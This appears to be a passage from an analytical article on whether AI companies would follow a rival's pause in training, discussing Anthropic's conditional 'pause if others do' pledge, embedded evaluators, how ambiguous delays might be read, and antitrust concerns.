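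A rival will follow only if it is in an assurance game itself. One with an advantage of 7 would use the time to get ahead. Neither Alexander nor Irving can point to a case that settles how often that would happen. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no company paused, so the letter didn't test whether others would follow one that did. The embedded evaluators are a more hopeful precedent. Anthropic committed to them on its own on 12 September, and Amodei says that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry 17 days later. But letting inspectors in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and the administration may have had its own reasons for recommending those steps.

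In June, Anthropic promised to pause if others do. Alexander had treated agreement to such a conditional pause as easier to get than agreement to a unilateral one. Irving disagrees, because a company that makes this promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond to its own actions. He says companies do not usually act on such evidence.

Anthropic's delay from November to January was ambiguous evidence of a slowdown. A rival could see it as the start of a slowdown that it ought to match, as a security upgrade, which is how Anthropic explained it, or as time the company needed anyway. A rival that had promised to pause "if others do" could defend any of these readings, and would find it most convenient to choose one that let it keep training.

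Irving's own plan needs some of the same judgement, since the company that stops first must decide whether any rival has followed. But the company has already stopped by then, so uncertainty about its rivals no longer prevents the first move. It could reduce the remaining ambiguity by announcing the date it will resume, what a rival would have to do before then, and who will check. Felstead thinks a pause carries little antitrust risk if each company decides on it independently. However, the more exactly the first company specifies what its rivals must do, the more its announcement resembles an offer of an agreement.
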